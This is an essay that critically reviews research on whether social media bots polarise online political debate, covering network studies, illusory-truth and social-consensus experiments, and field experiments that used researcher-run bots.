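The researchers put verified Twitter accounts that behaved like bots into a separate category called "media". These accounts belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures. They made up less than 1% of all accounts but were by far the most central, meaning that others retweeted them most. Unverified bots were only slightly more central than ordinary people.

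González-Bailón and De Domenico also tested whether bots had changed which news outlets got attention. They compared retweets with web-tracking data, which record how many people in a representative sample visit each news site. The outlets with the largest web audiences were often not the most retweeted. Outlets that did better on Twitter than on the web were retweeted by more bots, but also by more people. If one outlet has 400 bots among 1,000 retweeters and another has 40 among 100, the first has ten times as many bots but the same share. When the researchers compared the share of retweeters that were bots, the link between bots and an outlet's extra prominence on Twitter disappeared.

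| | Stella and colleagues | González-Bailón and De Domenico |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Catalan referendum | Catalan referendum and Yellow Vests |
| Accounts labelled as bots | Nearly one in three | About four in ten, not counting verified accounts |
| Network | Core of 12,000 accounts with repeated contact | Retweets among all accounts that formed one connected network |
| Measure of centrality | PageRank, which gives more weight to links from important accounts | Retweets received |
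| Result | People 1.8 times as central as bots | Verified accounts far ahead, bots slightly ahead of people |

### What the Catalan data support

The two headlines conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the tone of what bots repeated and the other is about who got retweeted. But the studies do disagree about whether bots or ordinary people were more central. The separate category for verified accounts probably doesn't explain this disagreement. If Stella and colleagues counted those accounts as bots, their bots should have looked more central, but they found the opposite.

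The choice of network is a more likely reason. Many people tweeted once or twice and got no response. They would lower the average for people in the full network, but the core of 12,000 accounts leaves them out. González-Bailón and De Domenico also adjusted for how many followers each account had. A bot with 100 followers and five retweets is less central than a person with 1,000 followers and 20 retweets, but it gets more retweets per follower.

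The later study also casts doubt on some of the earlier results. Its software found bot-like behaviour in 2,958 verified accounts that tweeted about the referendum, and these were the accounts people retweeted most. Stella and colleagues had reported that people in the independence camp directed almost 100 times as many interactions towards bots as people in the other camp did. If their "bots" included a few popular journalists or news outlets, part of that difference could come from people sharing the news.

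Their estimate that nearly a third of accounts were bots is also probably too high. On test data, their detector correctly classified 99% of bots but only 88% of people. At those rates, if it flagged a third of accounts, about 25% would actually be bots. If it correctly classified only 75% of the people in the Catalan debate, the true share would be about 11%.

Both studies support the claim that bot-like accounts were numerous and retweeted a lot, and that some people engaged with them. Neither suggests that unverified bots led the conversation. The claim that bots worsened the conflict depends only on the earlier study, which did not measure whether anyone became more hostile after encountering a bot. González-Bailón and De Domenico acknowledge that data like theirs cannot show effects on opinions.

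### Harder to predict, but not necessarily angrier

Bulat and Hilbert (2025), in *Quantifying Bot Impact*, asked whether bots make a political conversation harder to predict. They collected about 395,000 tweets about a televised 2019 debate between Democratic presidential candidates. They used software to rate each tweet for anger, fear, sadness, joy and disgust, then sorted the ratings for each emotion into four levels and split the resulting sequences of levels into stretches of 3,000 tweets.

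They calculated two quantities for each sequence, both in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The first, remaining uncertainty, is how unpredictable the next tweet is to an observer who knows the pattern so far. The second, predictive complexity, is how much of the past the observer needs to remember to make the best prediction. If anger alternates between levels 1 and 4, the remaining uncertainty is zero and the complexity is one bit, because the observer only needs to know which level came last. If all four levels are always equally likely, the uncertainty is two bits and the complexity is zero, because remembering the past does not help.

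Stretches with higher average bot scores had more of both. This is weak evidence about conflict, because a steady stream of furious tweets would be very predictable, while a conversation that veered between anger and calm would not.

Bulat and Hilbert's sample is also effectively smaller than the 650 sequences they analysed. Their 395,000 tweets contain only about 130 stretches of 3,000, and each stretch appears five times, once for each emotion. All the stretches come from one event, and their average bot scores ranged only from 0.024 to 0.081. Bulat and Hilbert leave open whether bots caused the unpredictability, noting that fragmented or emotional conversations may attract bots and that outside events may affect both.

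### Ranking as a rival cause

A platform's ranking software could also make a conversation angrier without any bots. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, August 2026) reports on a study of X in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere recruited 715 American users for the study. The users installed a browser extension that recorded their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects, and their "Following" feed. They also completed a questionnaire about their values.

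The algorithm tended to recommend posts that clashed with a user's values. Such posts can make people angry enough to reply, and the algorithm learns from these reactions to recommend more of them. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) adds that replies raised such posts' visibility more than other reactions did, and that the effect was stronger among Democrats.

This kind of ranking could create the patterns that researchers have attributed to bots. Suppose a politician posts an insult and hundreds of people reply angrily. The algorithm then shows the post to thousands more, and bots programmed to repost popular material share it. A researcher who later examines the records will find many bots sharing a popular, inflammatory post, even though it was already popular when they arrived. Bots and ranking may also reinforce each other, because the algorithm could count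 a bot's angry reply as engagement, just as it counts a person's.

The study shows that researchers need to account for ranking before they blame bots for angry conversations, though it concerns X's recent algorithm and can't show what Twitter's ranking did during the Catalan referendum. X may have created an opportunity to separate the effects of ranking and bots. According to 凤凰网, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the company cut its recommendations of such posts by an order of magnitude after the results came out. If hostility in replies fell sharply at that point while bot activity stayed about the same, ranking was probably an important cause.

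### Ties between protesters

Bots might also weaken a political movement from within. In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) examined Twitter activity around the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the killing of George Floyd. They mapped retweets at the peak of the protests, on 7–8 June 2020, and kept the 92,078 accounts at the core of the network. They then mapped the same accounts' retweets on 1–2 September to see which ties between people remained, and used data from early May as a baseline.

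The team measured cohesion in two ways. For 3,291 people, they calculated clustering, the share of pairs among each person's contacts who were linked to each other. For example, someone with four contacts has six possible pairs, so if three pairs are linked in June and one in September, clustering falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. They also found 642 tightly linked communities of at least three people and measured the share of possible ties between their members that existed.

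Clustering later tended to fall more, or rise less, among people whose contacts had more links to bots in June. Communities with denser links between people and bots also tended to lose more of their ties between people. Li and colleagues conclude that bots may harm activism more by breaking up the relationships that hold a movement together than by changing beliefs. They add that the effect has little to do with what the bots say, but they did not compare bots that posted different things.

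The result for personal networks depends heavily on what the model controls for. With no controls, the coefficient for contact with bots was −0.28. When the team controlled for baseline clustering, it shrank to −0.03 and was not statistically significant. When they also controlled for several account characteristics, it was −0.04 and just reached significance.

The team also reports that the loss was concentrated among supporters of the movement. In personal networks, the coefficient was about −0.06 for supporters and about +0.15 for everyone else. More contact with bots went with greater cohesion among people who were neutral or opposed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bots generally break human ties. The difference between supporters and others was no longer statistically significant when the team counted only retweets about Black Lives Matter in the later period. In communities,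 it was not significant in either version of the analysis.

The overall result for communities is more robust. It remained significant when the team adjusted for the number of people and their usual activity, when they used stricter definitions of a bot, and when they counted only retweets about the movement. But the way they defined communities may have produced part of this result. The smallest community they could include has three people and one bot, all linked to one another, so the ties between people can only decline. Larger communities usually lack some of the possible ties, both among people and between people and bots, so their human ties have less room to decline. The team adjusted for the number of people and for how closely they were linked in May, but not for how closely they were linked in June, when the decline began.

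A larger problem is that some clusters may both attract bots and break up sooner. For example, 20 strangers might all retweet the same shocking video in June. Bots retweet it too because it is popular, and by September the strangers have lost touch because they had no reason to stay in contact. Meanwhile, 20 members of a local campaign group share meeting notices that bots don't retweet, and they are still in contact in September. Only the cluster with bots has broken up, but the bots didn't cause the breakup.

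Detection errors add to the uncertainty. The team labelled 50,982 of the core accounts (55%) as bots at the main threshold, and still 42% at a stricter one. They counted an account as a bot only if two detection methods agreed, but both methods may mistake the same very active protesters for bots. If so, the measured contact with "bots" is partly contact with the busiest protesters, and the network of human ties leaves out many of the people who held the movement together.

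The same researchers concluded in a 2024 study that bots made activists' mood more negative but did not reduce their engagement. This is compatible with the newer result, because people can stay active after their contacts have lost touch with one another. But neither finding amounts to polarisation, because members of a fragmented movement may feel the same about their opponents as before.

To separate the effect of bots from that of heated moments, researchers would need to compare equally heated clusters whose contact with bots differed for some unrelated reason. Such a difference could arise if a platform removed a bot network that had attached itself to some protest groups but not others.

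### Whether bots predict the side people take

Aldayel and Magdy (2022), in *Characterizing the role of bots' in polarized stance on social media*, looked for a connection between bots and people's opinions. They started with more than 4,000 Twitter users who had taken a side on one of seven topics: atheism, climate change, Hillary Clinton, feminism, abortion, Brexit or immigration. For each user, they listed the accounts the user followed and those the user had retweeted, mentioned or replied to. The lists contained more than 19 million entries in total.

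Aldayel and Magdy then trained a program to predict each user's side from these lists. The program gives every account a weight based on how well it predicts a side. If nearly everyone who follows a certain preacher opposes atheism, for example, following that preacher is strong evidence of opposing it. They took the 1,000 accounts that best predicted each side and used Botometer to see how many were bots.

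Bots never made up more than 6% of the best predictors among accounts that users had contacted directly, but they made up 12% or 13% for some topics among accounts that users followed. Accounts of people with more than 10,000 followers made up over half of the best predictors on average. Aldayel and Magdy suggest that fears about bots spreading harmful messages may be exaggerated.

An account can predict people's opinions without influencing them. A bot called @VoteHillary2016 supported Clinton, but contact with it was among the best predictors of opposing her, perhaps because her opponents liked to argue with it. A bot that quoted the Bible helped to predict support for atheism. One strong predictor of opposition to atheism was an account whose post, unrelated to religion, told people to follow everyone who retweeted it.

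When a bot and its followers agree, people may have followed the bot because they already shared its views. Aldayel and Magdy acknowledge this, but they also write that bots have "some role", whether they form opinions or reinforce them. Their data do not show that bots do either, because someone may follow a bot, ignore it and believe what they believed before.

The program also predicted some opinions poorly. For climate change, it scored about 48 out of 100 on a measure that averages its performance on the two sides. If one side is much more common, a program that always guesses that side can score almost 50. The accounts it relied on may therefore be poor indicators of which side a person takes, yet climate change was one of the topics where bots appeared most often among followed accounts.

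The study also doesn't rule out a larger role for bots, because about 19% of the best predictors among directly contacted accounts no longer existed when the researchers checked, and some of these may have been bots. But if following bots strongly shaped people's opinions on these topics, bots would probably have been more common among the accounts that predicted those opinions.

### Bots inside echo chambers

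In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, González-Bailón and De Domenico report that bots and people formed clear communities in which they exchanged information. *Brexit and bots*, by Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco (2022), gives the most detailed picture of where bots sit in such communities. They collected more than 10 million English-language tweets containing "Brexit", posted by over a million accounts around the British general election of December 2019. They grouped the accounts by which politicians, journalists and other verified users they retweeted.

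Bots were present in all eight of the largest communities, which included supporters and opponents of Brexit, Labour supporters and an American group that supported Donald Trump. They made up 6.9% of accounts in the pro-Brexit community, 8.8% in the Labour one and 4.7% in the anti-Brexit one. These percentages depend on the Botometer threshold, which the researchers set so that the top 7% of accounts would count as bots. The comparison between communities is more informative, provided that Botometer makes similar mistakes in each.

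Bruno and colleagues calculated a participation score for each account to see whether it linked across communities. They took the share of the account's links that went to each community, squared each share, and subtracted the sum of the squares from 1. An account whose links all stay in one community scores 0. An account with eight links to its own community and two to another scores 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²), or 0.32.

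Bots tended to have lower scores than people and to be at the edge of their community. This could mean that their operators used them to reinforce like-minded groups. But an account automatically scores 0 if it has retweeted only one person and nobody has retweeted it. Bruno and colleagues note that many of the bots had made only one or a few retweets, which may explain part of the result.

Mistaking people for bots may also explain part of an apparent surge in bots. The share of active accounts classified as bots rose from about 2% to 11% on election day, and Bruno and colleagues suggest that operators sent them in to make Brexit a more prominent issue. But the number of active accounts also rose, from around 50,000 a day to 350,000, and the new accounts classified as bots tweeted less than the earlier ones. Many could have been people who rarely used Twitter and retweeted something about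 the election. An older version of Botometer had often mistaken such accounts for bots.

The study shows that bots were present in politically separate communities, but not that they created or maintained the separation. About 92% of the bots' retweets were of accounts that were neither bots nor later suspended by Twitter, while less than 1% of ordinary people's retweets were of bots. Bots in the pro-Trump community were retweeted more than bots elsewhere, almost 15 times each, but the average person in that community was retweeted about 34 times.

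Bots also produced too few reposts to account for the separation directly. They made 5.6% of all retweets and quotes in the Brexit data. If all of the bots' reposts and 90% of everyone else's stayed within the reposter's own community, the overall share staying within a community would be 0.056 × 100% + 0.944 × 90%, or about 90.6%. Without the bots, it would be 90%, and a map of the network would look almost the same. Simulated users also sort themselves into camps without any bots.

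This calculation leaves out any influence the bots had on people's choices. Bots could have encouraged people to share more of one side's posts by making them look popular, or driven people away from their opponents by making those opponents seem unpleasant. To detect these effects, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether those who encountered more bots later withdrew further into their own camp than similar people who encountered fewer.

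Bruno and colleagues checked that bots stayed at the edges of communities throughout the period, but they did not report whether people became more separated as the share of bots rose from 2% to 11%. Their data would allow at least a rough test of this. If people shared as much across communities on election day as they had two weeks earlier, the bots probably had little immediate effect on the separation. If people shared less, researchers would still have to rule out the election itself as the cause.

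## Experiments on repetition and apparent popularity

Platform records can show that bots repeated a claim, but not whether anybody believed it as a result. Psychologists have tested for this effect in experiments where they control who sees a claim and how often. Many bot posts could make a false story more credible through familiarity and apparent consensus. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They may also believe a claim because many others seem to, judging by how many accounts repeat it or how many likes and shares it has.

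When a few operators repeat a claim through many accounts, people may get the false impression that it is widespread, which is called a "frequency illusion" here. In psychology, the term usually means seeming to notice something everywhere after first becoming aware of it. For example, someone who has just learned a new word may seem to hear it every day, although it is no more common than before. Bots do make posts more frequent, but people misjudge how many people are behind them.

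### False headlines seen once before

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, tested the illusory truth effect using false headlines that had circulated around the time of the 2016 American election. They showed 949 people six true and six false headlines, laid out like Facebook posts, and asked whether they would share each one. After about a minute of unrelated questions, participants rated the accuracy of those 12 headlines and 12 new ones from 1 to 4.

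False headlines received an average accuracy rating of 1.65 when they were new and 1.77 when people had seen them once before. Most people still disbelieved them, but the number of participants whose average rating was on the "accurate" half of the scale rose from 38 (4%) to 73 (almost 8%). The effect was smaller but still present for headlines that people did not remember seeing.

The usual explanation is that people find a repeated statement easier to process and take this ease as a sign of truth. That would explain why the effect occurs even when people don't remember seeing the statement before. It also means that a single bot post doesn't have this effect until the reader sees the claim again, perhaps in a friend's post.

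In a further experiment with 940 people, Pennycook and colleagues counted only headlines that participants had not known beforehand. A week later, 566 of the participants returned. Their average rating was 1.60 for new false headlines, 1.66 for those they had seen once in the first session and 1.70 for those they had seen twice.

In both experiments, half of the participants first saw the false headlines with a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. The warning lowered accuracy ratings by about as much as one earlier exposure raised them, but in the main analyses people still rated headlines they had seen with a warning as more accurate than new ones. The evidence that repetition overcomes warnings is a little weaker than this suggests, because the effect disappeared for the warning group in the second experiment when Pennycook and colleagues included headlines that people already knew.

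Among participants who saw no warnings in the 949-person experiment, one earlier exposure raised the rating of false headlines that suited a person's politics from 1.78 to 1.93, and the rating of those that did not from 1.60 to 1.72. The gap between the two kinds of headline hardly changed, so a false story that reaches both political sides equally may leave both more misinformed without moving them much further apart. The experiment did not test what happens when each side sees only stories that suit its politics, or measure how the two sides felt about each other.

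Across all the headlines, the increase in perceived accuracy after one earlier exposure did not differ statistically significantly between Hillary Clinton's and Donald Trump's supporters. A single headline can give a misleading impression of this difference. For example, one headline claimed that a Black Lives Matter protester had accidentally shot himself in the face while taking a selfie. After one earlier exposure, the share who rated it accurate rose from 11.7% to 17.9% among Clinton's supporters and from 18.5% to 35.5% among Trump's, more than doubling the gap between the two groups.

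### What further repetitions add

An operator with hundreds of bots can repeat a claim far more than twice. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people plausible but little-known trivia, such as how long a giraffe's pregnancy lasts, up to 27 times in one session. A week later, participants rated these statements and some new ones from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

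| Times seen a week earlier | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, one showing raised the average rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 together added 0.61. Ratings for 9, 18 and 27 showings did not differ significantly.

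Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, which fits their data better than a straight line. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the number of encounters adds the same amount. If the final test counts as an encounter, the total doubles when the number of earlier showings rises from 0 to 1, from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 7. In the first experiment, ratings rose by 0.51 and 0.24 points over the first two steps and fell by 0.02 over the third. They seem to have levelled off sooner than a logarithmic curve would, although the estimates are imprecise with 51 people.

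The shape of the curve means that an operator gains more by reaching new people than by repeating a claim to the same person. If the figures from the second experiment apply, showing a claim once to each of 27 people raises their ratings by a total of about 16.7 points, almost 14 times the 1.23-point rise from showing it 27 times to one person. Real exposure to fake accounts tends to be concentrated among a few people.

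Too much repetition may also backfire. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who put one sentence about microcredit reducing poverty into a newspaper interview between one and seven times. Repetition seemed to make the sentence itself more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, and they then trusted the speaker less. In Hassan and Barber's own experiments, nobody was trying to persuade the participants, and all the statements were true. A feed in which dozens of accounts post the same slogan may be more like Koch and Zerback's interview than like those experiments.

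### The size of the effect

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The overall effect was 0.37 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between studies that used different scales. If truth ratings follow a bell curve, this means that about 64% of ratings for repeated statements are above the average rating for new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

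For news headlines, the figure was only 0.17, which corresponds to about 57%, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.34. Ye and colleagues suggest that people may read social media content more cautiously than trivia, and that researchers often chose headlines without checking that they were ambiguous. Headlines are closer than trivia to what bots post, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to what bots could achieve.

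The overall figure includes a correction for missing studies. The literature contained fewer small studies with weak or negative results than expected, probably because some were never published. The correction is an estimate, but with this many studies, publication bias is very unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### One voice or many

The number of people who report something can be good evidence that it is true, but only if they know it independently. Suppose five accounts say a factory is dumping waste in a river. A reader starts at even odds that the claim is true, and believes a local resident would be twice as likely to post it if it were true as if it were false. If the accounts belong to five independent residents, the odds should rise to 32 to 1, or about 97%. If one resident runs all five, the odds should rise only to 2 to 1, or about 67%. A reader who cannot tell that one person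 runs them all will be far too confident.

Pillai and Fazio (2024), in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, tested whether people consider how many others have shared a headline when judging whether it is true. They showed 229 people true headlines about science and other news, each next to a photograph of someone who had supposedly shared it. Some headlines appeared three times with the same person, and others three times with three different people. The participants then rated these and some new headlines, without the photographs, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

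Belief ratings averaged 3.66 for new headlines, 3.81 for those repeated by one person and 3.79 for those repeated by three people. Repetition had raised belief, but three people had raised it no more than one. Participants might have assumed that three people who shared an identical text had copied it, so Pillai and Fazio ran another experiment with 227 people, in which the three sharers each used different wording. The averages were 3.64 for new headlines, 3.81 for one person and 3.82 for three. Given the margin of error, the advantage of three people over one could be at most about 0.08 points.

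Participants only vaguely remembered who had shared which headlines. In the second of these experiments, they estimated on average that 1.84 people had shared the headlines that came from one person and that 2.11 people had shared those that came from three. When Pillai and Fazio asked what percentage of social media users would believe each headline, the answers averaged 56.2% for new headlines, 60.0% for those from one person and 59.9% for those from three.

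This is fairly direct evidence for a frequency illusion, although the effect was less than four percentage points. Hearing something repeatedly made it seem more widely believed, even when only one person had said it. Pillai and Fazio cite a 2007 study by Weaver and colleagues with a similar result for opinions. Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues reached the same conclusion about eyewitness accounts in *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation and confidence* (2012).

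Even if one account can do as much as three, an operator can still have reasons to run many. A person can mute or unfollow a single repetitive account, and a platform can suspend it. More accounts can also reach more feeds and raise the counts under a post. In addition, 50 replies under a single post are much easier to keep track of than three sharers scattered among dozens of unrelated headlines. Pillai and Fazio note that in earlier experiments, people were more likely to agree with a post when the comments beneath it agreed with one another. Bots that reply in one thread might therefore create an apparent consensus that the same bots could not create if their posts were scattered across a feed.

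Researchers disagree about how well people discount repeated claims that come from one source. Four newspaper articles that all quote the same economist provide less evidence than four that quote different economists. In a 2019 paper cited by Pillai and Fazio, Yousif and colleagues reported that people failed to distinguish this kind of false consensus from a true one. Connor Desai and colleagues later found that people were more confident in a claim when several independent sources supported it than when one source was repeated. People may be able to tell the difference when they can compare the articles side by side and see where the evidence came from. Readers can rarely do this with bots because the bots' shared operator is hidden.

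Trusting repetition may be sensible in ordinary life. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a mathematical model in which people form more accurate beliefs if they give repeated statements more credence, as long as the source usually tells the truth and sometimes makes mistakes. A friend who misremembers a date may give a different one next time, so hearing the same date twice is some evidence that it is right. This reasoning fails for bots because they will repeat a false claim as reliably as a true one.

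Repetition may also make the account that repeats a claim more credible. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach, 2025) reports four experiments in which people saw repeated and unrepeated statements paired with different individuals. In the first, with 90 participants, people found the individuals who had made repeated statements more credible. In the second, with 65, this credibility carried over to new statements from the same individuals. The effect did not appear in a third experiment with 180 people, who did not first rate the statements for truth, but it did appear in a larger one with 435 people, with or without such ratings. A bot might therefore gain credibility by repeating harmless claims and use it later for a false one, though none of the experiments tested this kind of deception.

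### Likes and shares

Counts of likes and shares let people judge popularity without remembering who said what. Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020) studied these counts in *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation*, using Fakey, an online game that imitates a social media feed. Players saw real articles, half of them from low-credibility sources, and could share, like, fact-check or skip each one. They earned points for sharing or liking mainstream articles and for fact-checking low-credibility ones. The game gave each article a random combined count of likes and shares, from zero to a million.

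Over 19 months, about 8,600 players saw some 120,000 articles. When the engagement count shown with an article was higher, players were more likely to like or share articles from low-credibility sources and less likely to fact-check them. The counts were random regardless of the article, which supports the conclusion that they caused the difference.

Avram and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the count and the rate of liking or sharing, which shows that the relationship was consistent but does not measure its size. They sorted the counts into tenfold ranges, such as 100 to 1,000, and correlated the order of these few ranges with the order of the average rates. The correlation would be a perfect 1 even if the rate rose by only 0.1 percentage points from each range to the next, from 10.0% in the lowest to 10.6% in the highest.

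The correlation for mainstream articles was also positive, at 0.66, so high counts did not help only dubious articles. Players knew that the game was about spotting dubious news, which may have made them more suspicious than usual. However, they were also looking for clues, and may have treated a large number beside an article as one.

Other experiments found that likes did not make false headlines more believable. In the largest experiment in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, with nearly 7,800 people, the average reliability rating of false headlines was 3.07 without likes, 2.76 with few likes and 2.68 with many. A smaller experiment showed a similar but non-significant pattern. Signs that other people endorsed a headline, however, did make it seem more reliable.

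These results are compatible with those from the game if people share popular articles for reasons other than believing them. A player might share a widely liked story because it seems important or amusing. Sharing shows the story to new people whether or not the sharer believes it, so this would be enough for an operator who only wants the story to spread, though a count alone may do little to change minds.

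Clearer information about what other people believe seems to have more effect than likes. In an experiment in *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating*, participants learned what ten people believed and were more likely to adopt a belief when they inferred that it was common. A like is more ambiguous, because people also like posts to be polite, to support a friend or to save them for later.

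*The Misleading count* describes experiments that added to each post a count of the users who had marked it as misleading. People were less willing to share false posts when the count was higher. The count was meant to counter misinformation, but bots could abuse it by marking true posts as misleading, just as they can inflate likes on false ones.

### Readers who check for accuracy

In most of these experiments, people did not judge whether the statements were true when they first saw them. Repetition has a much weaker effect when they do. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, showed people 60 statements about invented products and then asked them to rate those and 60 new ones for truth. The 527 people who had only read the statements at first rated the repeated ones clearly higher than the new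 ones. The other 519, who had rated each statement for truth when they first saw it, did not rate the two sets significantly differently.

Bell and colleagues recruited the two groups for separate experiments, so the groups could have differed in other ways. But Calvillo and Smelter got the same result with news headlines in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (2020). They compared people who first rated how interesting the headlines were with people who first rated how truthful they were. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole literature, with an average effect of 0.42 when people first did an unrelated task and 0.10 when they first judged truth.

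The protection may not last, because an earlier study cited by Bell and colleagues found that the effect returned after a week. The protection also depends on users checking each post for accuracy, which many probably don't do. People scrolling through a feed are more likely to be looking for something interesting, so normal use may be close to the conditions in which repetition works.

Source labels did not help people who were only reading. Bell and colleagues marked some statements as advertising and others as results of scientific studies. Repetition raised the ratings of both, and the difference between them was not significant. Whether advertising made up 20% or 60% of what people read also made no difference. Labelling an account as automated might likewise do little to stop its claims from becoming familiar, though the experiment did not test such labels.

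In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, people who got a sign at first exposure that a statement was false later rated it, on average, as slightly less true than new statements, but general warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, conclude from their own experiments that general warnings do reduce the credibility that repetition adds, so it remains unclear whether such warnings work.

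### Claims too absurd to gain

Pennycook and colleagues also gave 409 people statements that almost nobody believes, such as that the earth is a perfect square. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating was 1.11 for new statements and 1.13 for repeated ones, a difference that could easily be chance. In the same experiment, repetition raised the average rating of false but plausible trivia from 3.39 to 3.77.

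A year later, two members of the team reached a different conclusion. In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) used a simulation and a new experiment to argue that repetition increases belief in all statements, but that the effect is easiest to observe for ambiguous ones. For example, someone may be so sure a statement is false that they would still choose the lowest rating after becoming slightly less sure, so the scale would not register the change. The practical consequence for a bot operator is the same on either view, because a person who moves from certain to nearly certain disbelief still rejects the claim.

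In *Repetition increases both the perceived truth and fakeness of information*, Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020) found across three experiments that repetition could make people more likely to think a statement was used as fake news on social media, whether or not it was true. When they asked whether statements were false without mentioning a context, repetition made the statements seem less false. People may therefore interpret familiarity differently depending on the question they have in mind. Someone who already suspects that a topic is full of bots might take a familiar claim as a sign of manipulation.

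Belief also does not necessarily change what people plan to do. In an experiment in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who saw false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them as more accurate (2.56 on average) than people who saw them once (2.18). Their intentions to get vaccinated did not change correspondingly. Repeating false pro-vaccine headlines did not significantly raise their accuracy ratings.

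### From bot posts to a reader's belief

None of these experiments used bots. The researchers showed every participant the claim, often several times within an hour, whereas a bot operator has to get it past a platform's ranking software and into the feed of someone who is paying attention. Avram and colleagues argue that fake accounts can inflate engagement counts until real people make a story go viral. Their game supports the part about how people respond to counts, but it does not show that bots can raise the counts enough or that people who then see the story come to believe it.

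Shao and colleagues found accounts that posted the same article hundreds of times. These accounts may have added little to the article's reach, but they could have made it more familiar to their existing followers. Researchers cannot estimate this effect without knowing how many of the repeated posts each follower saw.

A rough calculation suggests the effect might be small. Suppose bots show a false headline once to each of 20,000 people, 18,000 of whom would have seen it once anyway. The bots give 2,000 people a first exposure and 18,000 a second. In the one-week follow-up by Pennycook and colleagues, a first exposure added 0.06 points on the four-point scale and a second added 0.04. If the same figures applied here, the 20,000 people would rate the headline about 0.04 points higher on average when they next saw it. A survey comparing 1,000 of them with 1,000 similar people whom the bots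 had not reached would probably miss the difference.

A campaign could have a larger effect than this if it repeated many plausible claims over months to people who rarely check them, or a smaller one if its posts looked like spam. To measure the whole effect, researchers could recruit volunteers, use a browser extension to hide known bot posts from half the volunteers, chosen at random, and later ask everyone whether the claims were true, how many people believed them and how they felt about the other side. Comparing the two halves would capture the full direct effect of the bots' posts on those readers, but would miss any influence that reached both halves through other people.

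## Experiments in which researchers ran the bots themselves

Researchers who run their own bots know which accounts are automated, so they don't need detection software. They can also choose at random which people encounter a bot, which lets them tell whether the bot caused any later difference between those people and the rest.

Few experiments have had both advantages in full. In some, users partly chose how many bots they encountered, and in others the researchers still needed software to classify the accounts around their bots.

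### Several bots with the same message

In *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (2017), Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to pass on a message if it reaches them from several accounts. Students at the Technical University of Denmark built 39 Twitter bots with invented personalities and a stated home in the San Francisco area. The bots followed many accounts, unfollowed those that did not follow back within a day, and shared with each other a list of those that did, so that many users followed several bots. By November 2014, the bots had about 25,000 followers. Over the next two and a half weeks, they promoted eight new hashtags, mostly harmless ones such as #getyourflushot and #highfiveastranger.

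The team then compared two models of how the hashtags spread. In simple contagion, each viewing has the same independent chance of leading to a retweet, so the total chance rises almost in proportion to the number of viewings. If the chance is 2% per viewing, for example, the total is 9.6% after five. In complex contagion, the chance depends on how many different accounts a message comes from, and it stays low until that number approaches a threshold. It might be 1% with up to three accounts and 10% with five. The team could not observe which tweets a user had seen, so they repeated the comparison under a range of assumptions. Complex contagion fitted the data better under all of them, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

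This is better evidence for a threshold than for the importance of separate accounts. The two models differ in the shape of the curve as well as in what they count. Mønsted and colleagues also mention in a technical note that most bots took part only once in each campaign, so the number of times a user could have seen a hashtag was often the same as the number of bots it came from. To separate the effects of these two numbers, the team would have needed some users who got five posts from one bot and others who got one post from each of five. Pillai and Fazio varied the two separately in the laboratory and found that three sharers raised belief no more than one did, although people may pass on a hashtag for reasons other than believing it.

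The researchers also did not randomly assign how many bots each user followed. People who follow back any account that follows them may also retweet more readily. Some of the users who followed and retweeted the bots may have been bots themselves, because the students' bots had looked for accounts that advertised that they follow back, and the team removed only the obvious fakes.

### A month of opposing views

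*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) came closer to testing whether bots can drive groups apart. In October 2017, the researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random subset of each group $11 to follow a bot for a month. Participants knew it was a bot and would retweet 24 messages a day, but not what the messages would be about. The bot for Democrats retweeted conservative politicians, commentators and organisations, and the bot for Republicans retweeted liberal ones.

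About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans accepted. The team paid them up to $18 more for weekly quizzes that checked whether they were reading the messages. The quizzes included identifying an animal whose picture the bot had posted and then deleted.

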